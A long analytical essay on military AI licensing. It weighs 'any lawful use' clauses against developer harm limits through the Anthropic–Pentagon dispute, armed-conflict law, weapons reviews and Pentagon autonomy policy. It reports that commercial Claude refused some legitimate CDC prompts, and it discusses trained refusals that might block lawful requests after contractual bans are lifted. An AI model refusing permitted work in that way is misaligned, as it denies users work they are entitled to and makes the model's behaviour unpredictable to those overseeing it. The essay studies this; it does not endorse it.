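# Lawful use or stricter harm limits: two standards for restricting military AI

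## The two standards and the dispute that set them against each other

Armed forces now license general-purpose AI models from private companies, and the terms of each licence determine what the military may do with the model. Suppose a military wants to put such a model in a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. No treaty bans these weapons outright. Their use, like that of any weapon, is governed by the law of armed conflict (the rules on how war may be fought, also called international humanitarian law). A state that follows those rules acts legally, but the company that built the model may still forbid the use.

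Under the lawful-use standard, the customer (the government body that uses the model, directly or through a contractor) may use the model for anything the applicable law permits. Under a harm limit, the developer (the company that trains the model and sets the terms of supply) bans a use because of the harm it may cause, whether or not the use is legal.

Neither standard permits illegal uses, since a developer's harm limits do not release anyone from the law. The standards differ only over lawful uses that the developer wants to rule out. The number of such uses depends partly on the developer and partly on the law. A harm limit adds little if legislators have already banned the practice, but it may be the only restriction on a practice they have not yet considered.

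The dispute that brought the choice between the two standards to public attention had narrowed to two uses of AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its model Claude to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted both prohibitions removed, and the relationship broke down in early 2026.

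Most of the public detail about the breakdown comes from litigation. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts that the parties did not dispute. Several of the findings about how Claude works are undisputed only in the sense that Anthropic submitted evidence and the government did not rebut it. That is weaker support than matching independent accounts from both sides, but much stronger than a press release.

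### How a general-purpose model reaches a military

Claude is a large language model, a system trained on very large datasets to find patterns in language and generate text. With access to software tools, it can also carry out tasks with little or no direction from the user. Its main market is civilian, with enterprise customers bringing in roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The maker of an artillery shell determines most of what the shell can do by design, but the developer of a general-purpose model determines much less, because the same capacity that lets an office worker summarise contracts lets an analyst summarise intercepted communications. Much of the restriction on military use therefore depends on the terms under which the model is supplied.

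A contractor usually stands between the developer and the customer. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, in a cloud environment approved for data classified up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national-security customers, which also reached it through partner platforms. Other defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, or use it to make those products.

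Anthropic delivers each new model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Before anyone uses it in operations, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. The district court found that once the model is running, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask of it. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests before replacing the old one.

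The companies that operated the platforms agreed to Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work, so Anthropic's bans reached the military partly through another company's contract. This arrangement also meant that Anthropic could learn of a particular use only secondhand. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Scientific American noted that Anthropic has disputed that the executive meant to signal disapproval. The Pentagon later cited an executive's question to a contractor as a reason for distrust. However, the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then told officials that the company did not object to the use in question.

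### Where a restriction can sit

A developer can place a restriction in the model's training, in software that monitors the model, or in the contract.

Training comes first. The developer adjusts the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. One result is trained refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Because this tendency is part of the model, it works on a classified network with no connection to the developer, and even if nobody at the company ever learns what the user asked.

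Automatic monitoring is separate software that runs alongside the model. In the commercial version of Claude, it can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and it can sometimes intervene.

The usage policy is the contractual list of uses that the developer permits and forbids. It does not change what the model can do. A developer that discovers a violation can complain or use whatever remedies the contract provides, but only the customer's good faith prevents violations that the developer would not detect.

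Technical restrictions can obstruct legitimate official work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The government's lawyers repeatedly referred to the incident in court. The incident is decent evidence that limits made for the general public can cause this problem, but weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the agency did not have.

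Claude Gov had some version of all three layers. They differed a good deal in strength:

- **Training.** Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, describes safety guardrails different from those of the standard models. Commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material, for instance, and Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it.
- **Monitoring.** A limited safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not intervene or change the model's behaviour.
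- **Usage policy.** By January 2026 the version for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were there throughout.

The district court called this usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing. That leaves open whether Claude Gov itself would have declined to help with one of the two banned uses. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, thought Claude Gov would likely refuse less often than commercial Claude but keep some capacity to refuse, most naturally for the two banned uses. Özden inferred this from Anthropic's public description of the product, acknowledged that the exact content of the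 principles behind Claude Gov's training was unclear, and reported no test of the model.

The uncertainty also worried the government, which, according to Lawfare, was concerned that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took this concern seriously. Its majority noted that by Anthropic's own admission "the company encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A model already in place might be static, but the Pentagon would want newer ones, and Anthropic would train each of them. The district court was less persuaded, because the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. Both observations seem right as far as they go, since testing can reveal a refusal that testers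 look for but gives less assurance about situations they haven't tried.

The standard chosen in the contract therefore does not determine how the model behaves. The model may still refuse a use after the Pentagon has had the ban on it removed from the usage policy. If Anthropic keeps the ban, the customer promises not to request that use, but the model may still be able to carry it out.

### From first use to the supply-chain designations

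US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. For more than a year the two bans caused no recorded trouble. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude was authorised for the government's most sensitive unclassified workloads. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic announced another agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

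The disagreement began in autumn 2025 (Anthropic dates it to September), when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them.

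From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

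Michael understood Anthropic's position differently. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. He called this an "approval role" in operational decisions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from the usage policies themselves. The two descriptions are closer than they look, because allowing exceptions makes a ban less rigid but gives the developer an approval role if only it can grant them.

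In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the Pentagon's position general policy. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). By February, a senior official had complained to the news site Axios of a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions and said that negotiating individual uses with the company was unworkable.

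Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. Alternatively, he warned, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

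Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but maintained that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably. The following afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post that followed, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, and required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

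The formal papers came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memorandum of reasons on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received notice of two designations under separate statutes. Congress wrote the statute at issue in California to address the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. A designation under it bars a company from supplying such systems as a contractor or subcontractor.

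Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Any harm limit does this, so if it were a sufficient ground by itself, every supplier with a harm limit would present the same risk. Michael also relied on the alleged approval role, Anthropic's conduct in the press and the executive's question about the use of Claude in operations.

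### Two questions that the dispute runs together

The courts have ruled on whether the government could lawfully respond to Anthropic's refusal as it did, which is a separate question from which lawful uses a developer should allow. The California court ruled against the government in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for it in September under the other statute. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the D.C. Circuit case, and the government opposes the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

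Neither case depended on whether the two bans were good policy. A person could think that Anthropic was wrong to insist on its bans and that the government broke the law in punishing it, or that the bans were wise and the designations legal. The district court recorded as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, and Anthropic told the appeals court that its case was not about forcing the Pentagon to do business with it. A customer that wants the lawful-use standard can therefore decline to buy from a developer that insists on harm limits. The merits of each standard depend on other questions, starting with how much the law of armed conflict already forbids.

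## What the law of armed conflict forbids, permits and leaves to judgement

States set out the main rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Most of the rules concern what an armed force attacks and how much care it takes, whatever equipment it uses. AI models now help to plan attacks, but an officer who finds a target with the help of Claude has to follow the same rules as one who finds it on a paper map.

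### The core rules

Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48, in the treaty text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

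Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A school can meet both conditions while soldiers use it as a barracks and stop meeting them when the soldiers leave. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not in military use.

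Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

Proportionality protects civilians whom the attacker expects to harm but does not target. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the harm and advantage expected before the attack, so a strike that kills far more people than anyone could have expected may have been lawful, and a reckless strike may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody.

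Article 57 requires precautions before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What these duties require in practice depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". Queguiner, writing in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats them as clear standards of conduct, but says their wording is flexible because mistakes are inevitable and military and humanitarian interests are not always easy to balance.

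Combatants have some protection too. Article 35 bans weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to this law, considers the ban's meaning unclear, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has tried to develop objective criteria. This rule has the least to do with AI, because a bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a program aimed it.

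### Which of these rules bind the United States

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty itself does not bind it. It is still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* describes custom as an important source of binding rules in armed conflict. An ICRC casebook explains that the rules on conducting hostilities are mainly found in the Protocol and, in parallel, in custom, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars.

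The ICRC's account of customary law includes all the core rules in some form. Its list contains the bans on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks, and Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study. However, a state can accept that a customary rule exists and still disagree with the ICRC about its exact content.

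The Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes both distinction and proportionality in its chapter on principles, which *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) reproduces for a training exercise. The packet warns students that the manual gives the Pentagon's views and does not reflect an international consensus. The manual acknowledges that interpretations of a principle may vary with the situation.

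The manual defines military necessity as a principle that justifies whatever is needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, provided that the law of war does not prohibit it. Until the end of the Second World War, Germany claimed that necessity could override the rules, but war-crimes tribunals rejected that doctrine. According to the manual, states already considered military needs when they wrote the law, so an army cannot use those needs to justify breaking the rules. This is a good argument against doing less than the law requires, but it does not show that the law already contains every restriction worth having.

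In 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to recognise a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In announcing the change, the Pentagon said commanders could still act quickly on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

Much then depends on which information counts as available. On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. According to Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, defence officials said that the US government had intelligence that the building had been converted into a school, but that the strike's planners never received it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter”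 Ethos*, an opinion article, adds that maps clearly labelled the school and satellite images showed a children's sports field.

If the planners had known what the building was, the rule of distinction would have forbidden the strike. They apparently did not know, so the legal question is whether they did everything feasible to find out. Neither account settles this, but the maps make it harder to believe they did.

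### The killing that the law permits

The law of armed conflict permits a great deal of deliberate killing. Under Article 43 of the Protocol, combatants have the right to take a direct part in hostilities, and the enemy may attack them in return. An army may bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, because soldiers gain protection only through capture, surrender, or incapacity from wounds or sickness. *Out of the loop*, a legal article on autonomous weapons, points out that this law was never meant to ensure a "fair fight". A side does not break the law merely because it can kill enemy soldiers by machine at no risk to its own.

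The law also permits a commander to attack knowing that civilians will die, as long as the target is a military objective, the planners have taken feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive under the proportionality rule. The Pentagon's manual states that military necessity justifies certain incidental harms that inevitably result from lawful military action. A developer could therefore object to many harms that the law allows.

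Two commanders can accept the same estimates and still disagree about whether incidental harm is excessive. In an invented example, an enemy rocket battery stores its ammunition in a workshop in a town. Analysts estimate that a strike on the workshop would stop the battery from firing for three days, during which a friendly brigade has to cross a river within its range. They expect the strike to kill ten civilians in the flats next door. One commander judges ten civilian deaths excessive for three days of safer crossing and refuses, while the other does not and orders the strike.

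Neither commander has misread the rule. To turn it into a calculation, a commander would have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for each day of silence. If the first commander would accept at most two, her limit for three days is six deaths. If the second would accept five, his limit is fifteen. Ten deaths is above her limit and below his, and nothing in the text of Article 51 makes two a better rate than five. Commanders seldom reason with explicit rates, but their decisions imply something similar.

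A more accurate estimate resolves only some disagreements between the commanders. If an AI model corrects the estimate from ten deaths to four, both will attack, and if it corrects the estimate to forty, both will refuse. If it corrects the estimate to eight, they will still disagree. A model can also recommend a decision, but it then applies a learned weighting of civilian deaths against military advantage that the law does not supply.

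The duty to take precautions can sometimes end the disagreement. If the residents are out during the day, a strike at noon might kill two people instead of ten and keep the battery out of action for just as long. Both commanders would then have to wait until noon, if that were feasible. When no such option exists, the law leaves the choice to the commander's judgement.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

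Some legal decisions come long before a commander has a target. Article 36 requires a weapons review, in which a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare determines whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The ICRC's 2006 guide sets out the steps for reviewing whether a weapon is lawful. Reviewers first look for a specific ban, such as those on poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If they find none, they check the weapon and its normal or expected use against the general rules. Where no rule covers the weapon, they should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a fallback called the Martens clause. They need evidence about the weapon's accuracy and failure rate, and about whether its user can confine its effects to the target. They do not have to anticipate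 every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

The state carries out the review, usually through its defence ministry, and the guide recommends that lawyers work with military, technical, medical and environmental experts. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and "cannot simply rely on the vendor or manufacturer's position". A developer's assurance that its model is fit for some use therefore cannot replace that review. The state still needs the developer's data, because the developer knows things about the model that a buyer cannot observe.

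The ICRC's *Legal Review of New weapons* reports that the vast majority of states are parties to the Protocol, and so have accepted the Article 36 duty to review new weapons. However, only a few countries are known to have set up formal procedures for this, according to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*. In March 2026, *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, still found that only some states carry out the reviews, with large differences in rigour and openness. States do not have to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely check them. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but does review weapons, and Hammerton (2025) notes in *LAWS Need Laws* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons includes a legal review.

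General-purpose models fit this procedure badly. A ministry that licenses Claude to summarise supply reports has not acquired a weapon in any ordinary sense. If engineers later connect the same model to a drone's targeting system, it becomes part of a weapon, and this modification of the weapon calls for a new review under the ICRC's guide.

The difficult case lies between these two, where the model ranks possible targets and an officer decides which to attack. The guide covers weapons and also the ways forces use them under their doctrine and operating procedures, so a state could review AI-assisted targeting as a method of warfare. A strict reader could object that the model is office software and the missile has already passed its review, but the broader reading seems better because such a tool can greatly change what the missiles hit. However, the guide leaves doubtful cases to the state's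 own review authority, so a government unwilling to review the tool may never have to.

Even a willing reviewer would struggle to identify the "normal or expected use" of a model with thousands of uses. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition of AI weaponisation that avoids this problem. They would count a system as weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. A model that can produce new software exploits would qualify before any army had used it. The proposal comes from a critique of export controls, where officials have to judge a system before they know who will use it. It would help less in a weapons review, because the reviewer has to test a particular use against particular rules.

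Because Anthropic replaces its models instead of patching them, a state may also learn little about the next version from reviewing the current one. Dorsey and colleagues argue that a company's safeguards can add precaution before a system is in use but cannot replace the state's review. They are surely right about the legal duty, but in a state that conducts no reviews, the company's safeguards may be the only check before use.

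### Whether a human must judge each attack

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires a person to judge each attack as it happens. The ICRC states its view most fully in a 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Under the paper's definition, a weapon is autonomous if a person only activates it and the weapon then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle.

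According to the ICRC, the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination. Machines may, in its view, perform technical tasks. The ICRC relies partly on the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and maintains that the decision to launch a weapon is always a human one.

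The ICRC does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is illegal. Armed forces already use several weapons that meet its definition, including mines and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Apart from mines, they mostly use these weapons against military objects, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can intervene. A person can judge such an attack in advance because the weapon is unlikely to encounter anything unexpected. That is much harder with a weapon that will search a town for hours.

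Dorsey and colleagues take a stricter position. They accept that the law contains no explicit ban but argue that it presupposes human judgement in applying its core rules. They consider compliance "exceedingly difficult if not impossible" if nobody meaningfully evaluates the context when the weapon applies force. In their view, this is true above all against fighters without uniforms, whom an attacker can identify only by what they seem to be doing.

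The United States has resisted a ban on autonomous weapons and regulates them through policy. The Pentagon's directive, as quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. The directive applies these rules to weapons that need no further action from an operator, so American policy allows a weapon to strike when no person is acting at that moment. It also allows the amount of human judgement to vary.

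Both sides place the legal duties on people, but they disagree about how closely a person's judgement must be tied to the particular strike. The most permissive reading of Article 57 is that it requires an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it, so a machine that verified targets better than a soldier would satisfy the rule. The phrase "those who plan or decide" counts against that reading because it plainly refers to people. But the phrase does not specify when they must decide, and an officer who releases a well-tested weapon into a defined area has also decided upon an attack. The ICRC therefore has the better argument about who must judge, but the treaty's text gives less support to its position on how long before the strike the judgement may be made.

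### What the law does not cover

Anthropic's two bans concern autonomous weapons and a state's surveillance of its own population. The law of armed conflict regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them as a class, and it has no rule on such surveillance.

The law separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) criticised Human Rights Watch for blurring this line when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards. He replied that if this were true of every such weapon, they would already be illegal and no new ban would be needed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that the principle of distinction fundamentally regulates the use of weapons, not the weapons themselves.

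The ICRC agrees that the law does not name autonomous weapons, but maintains that existing rules already prohibit some types altogether. It wants a new treaty to clarify and extend the limits. Any ban would also need to define autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means. A ban that used the ICRC's broad definition and made no exceptions would prohibit the guns that protect ships from missiles.

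The rules on attacks do not cover domestic surveillance, because the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and a government that reads its citizens' messages is not committing an act of violence. The Pentagon's manual lists intelligence-gathering among the measures that military necessity may justify in war. Any limits on mass domestic surveillance come from constitutions, statutes and human rights law, which differ from country to country.

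The law of armed conflict also applies in the same way whether or not the war itself is legal. The preamble to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (printed in Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series, in 1978) requires states to apply the Protocol's rules in full, without any adverse distinction based on the origin of the conflict or the causes of the parties. Dorsey and colleagues called the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 a stark violation of the international ban on the use of force. If they are right, the war was illegal from the first day, but a lawyer would still judge each strike by the ordinary rules of distinction and proportionality. A model could therefore help to plan a campaign that is unlawful as a whole even though every strike in it complies with those rules.

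These rules apply only during armed conflict, according to the definition in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. Outside armed conflict, human rights law and domestic law govern the use of force, and officers generally may not kill people merely because they belong to a hostile group. Governments sometimes dispute whether a strike is part of an armed conflict, and the answer may determine whether a killing was lawful.

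### Limits that militaries set for themselves

Rules of engagement, the orders about when and how troops may use force, are often stricter than the law. They can set a numerical limit on civilian deaths, which the rule of proportionality does not. If the two commanders at the river had been under orders to refer any strike likely to kill more than five civilians to a general, neither could have ordered the strike alone. The number five would have had no basis in the treaty, but it would have made their decisions consistent. When weapons reviewers approve a weapon on conditions, the ICRC's guide says those conditions should go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

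The Pentagon has described such restraint as routine. In its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, quoted in *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, it noted that US forces regularly apply "heightened policy standards" that protect civilians more than the law of war requires. The Pentagon's own rules of engagement also constrain it beyond what is in the law, which is what Emil Michael complained Anthropic's terms would do. The stronger form of his complaint is that a private company would set the limit, whereas commanders can tighten or relax their own rules as a war changes and answer to elected leaders for the result.

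That flexibility also means the limits can disappear while the law stays the same. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements* describes the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm as a unilateral effort, and a state can usually abandon a unilateral policy on its own. Early in the Iran war, Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement". Heard recently reported that within months of Hegseth's arrival, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90 percent. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation, although the United States had co-founded the effort.

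Congress had made some of the protections mandatory, which limits what Hegseth can cut, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the cuts may have broken the law. Five months into the war, officials were considering restoring up to half of the lost posts. But the Pentagon can withdraw by order any policy that no statute requires. After that, a contract written to the lawful-use standard would let the military use the model in any way the law allows, whereas a developer's harm limit would stay in place until the two parties changed the contract.

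## What "any lawful use" means as a contract term

Hegseth ordered the lawful-use standard into Pentagon contracts in one sentence on the fifth page of the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum to its senior leaders and commanders issued on 9 January 2026. He directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July.

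The order applies to contracts for every kind of AI service, from payroll assistants to targeting tools. Hegseth did not distinguish between new and existing contracts, although a buyer normally needs the supplier's consent to widen a licence it has already signed. In the sentence before the order, he calls for models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications. That is narrower than the order, because a use such as searching personnel files is lawful but hardly a military application.

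Neither sentence clearly covers refusals that a model learns in training. Hegseth's objection to ideological "tuning" concerns training, but only training that makes a model's answers less truthful. A model that declines to plan a strike has not given a false answer, and no usage policy has stopped it. A supplier could therefore accept the clause and deliver a model that still refuses some lawful requests.

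Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A standard clause suits that timetable because officials would not have to study a new usage policy with each release.

Hegseth did not define "lawful" or supply the wording of the clause. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers templates for AI contracts, but these carry out a separate instruction that models be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) mentions no lawful-use wording in them. What the phrase permits therefore depends on which law counts, as of what date, who decides whether a use is lawful, and what happens if a use turns out to be unlawful.

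### Which law counts

American officials must obey the Constitution and acts of Congress as well as the law of armed conflict, which a soldier may think of first on reading "lawful". Suppose an intelligence unit on a base in Texas buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to map the daily movements of everyone in a nearby town. The law of armed conflict doesn't apply, because there is no armed conflict there. If "lawful" referred only to that body of law, the clause would permit the search without further inquiry.

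Under the ordinary meaning of "lawful," a lawyer would also have to consider the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches; the Privacy Act, which restricts the records that federal agencies keep on individuals; and the statutes on intelligence collection. Whether or not those laws forbid the search, "lawful" in the clause covers far more law than the rules on attacks. The clause also permits many uses that have nothing to do with war.

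Executive orders are less secure than statutes because the president can amend them without asking Congress. Executive Order 12333, for example, sets many of the rules for collecting intelligence about Americans. An order that rests on the president's constitutional or statutory powers binds the executive branch officials below him, so there is a good case that a use that breaches it is unlawful.

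It is less clear whether a "lawful" use must also comply with department policy. An officer who ignores a binding regulation may be punished under military law, and in that sense ignoring it is unlawful. But if the department's leaders approve an exception, no one has disobeyed the regulation. A contract can settle the question by mentioning policy expressly, as OpenAI's does. On its own, the phrase "any lawful use" probably does not require compliance with policy, because lawyers do not usually call an agency's internal instructions law.

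### Directive 3000.09

That reading matters most for Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's main policy on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". In talks at the United Nations, American officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

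The review process is more demanding. Before a military service begins formal development of a fully autonomous weapon, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before it fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials check that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will break off or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. They also look for evidence of realistic testing.

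Several kinds of weapon need no such approval: weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle unaided, and some forms of electronic attack on equipment. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so a model could run a hacking operation by itself without a review under this policy. For weapons that do need approval, the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

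The Pentagon wrote the directive that restrains it and can rewrite it. A deputy secretary signed the current version, and a later deputy secretary could replace it without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, but Congress could block a change only by passing a law.

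The 2023 directive was apparently still in force when Tan argued in 2026 that its definitions needed no overhaul, but the January memorandum had put pressure on it without naming it. The Department of War told its AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, and told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification. It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", under Emil Michael's office, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that authority covers the senior review of autonomous weapons, which is not required by statute. However, the directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and Hegseth did not explain which rule prevails.

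Suppose the Army fields an autonomous drone that has passed its legal weapons review but skipped the senior review. The developer's licence covers the drone if "lawful" refers only to law in the narrower sense, but not if it also includes department policy. The broader reading favours the developer only slightly, because the deputy secretary can bring the drone within the licence by signing a waiver.

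### The law of which date

The law may change while a contract is in force. A clause that permits "any lawful use" without specifying a date most naturally refers to the law at the time of the use. If Congress bans a practice in the contract's second year, the licence no longer covers it. If Congress repeals a ban, or the president revokes an order, the licence expands without the developer's consent.

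A developer could instead ask for a contract that defines lawful use by the law in force when the parties signed. This would matter only if the law later became looser. The old rule would still apply as a contract term and forbid a use that the law now allows, so it would have the same effect as a harm limit, even though the parties wrote it as a reference to law. If the law became stricter, the earlier definition would achieve nothing, because no contract can authorise what Congress has since made illegal.

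The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse such a clause. If it had several suppliers, it might have to work out in 2029 which repealed rules from 2026 still applied to each model. A commander who had followed every current order could still breach a licence.

Courts can also change what is lawful without any change in the text of the law. In 2018, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. In 2017, many lawyers thought such a search was lawful without one. A clause tied to the date of signature would also have to specify whether it meant the law as courts understood it on that date or as they later interpreted the law in force at signing.

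### Lawful in whose opinion

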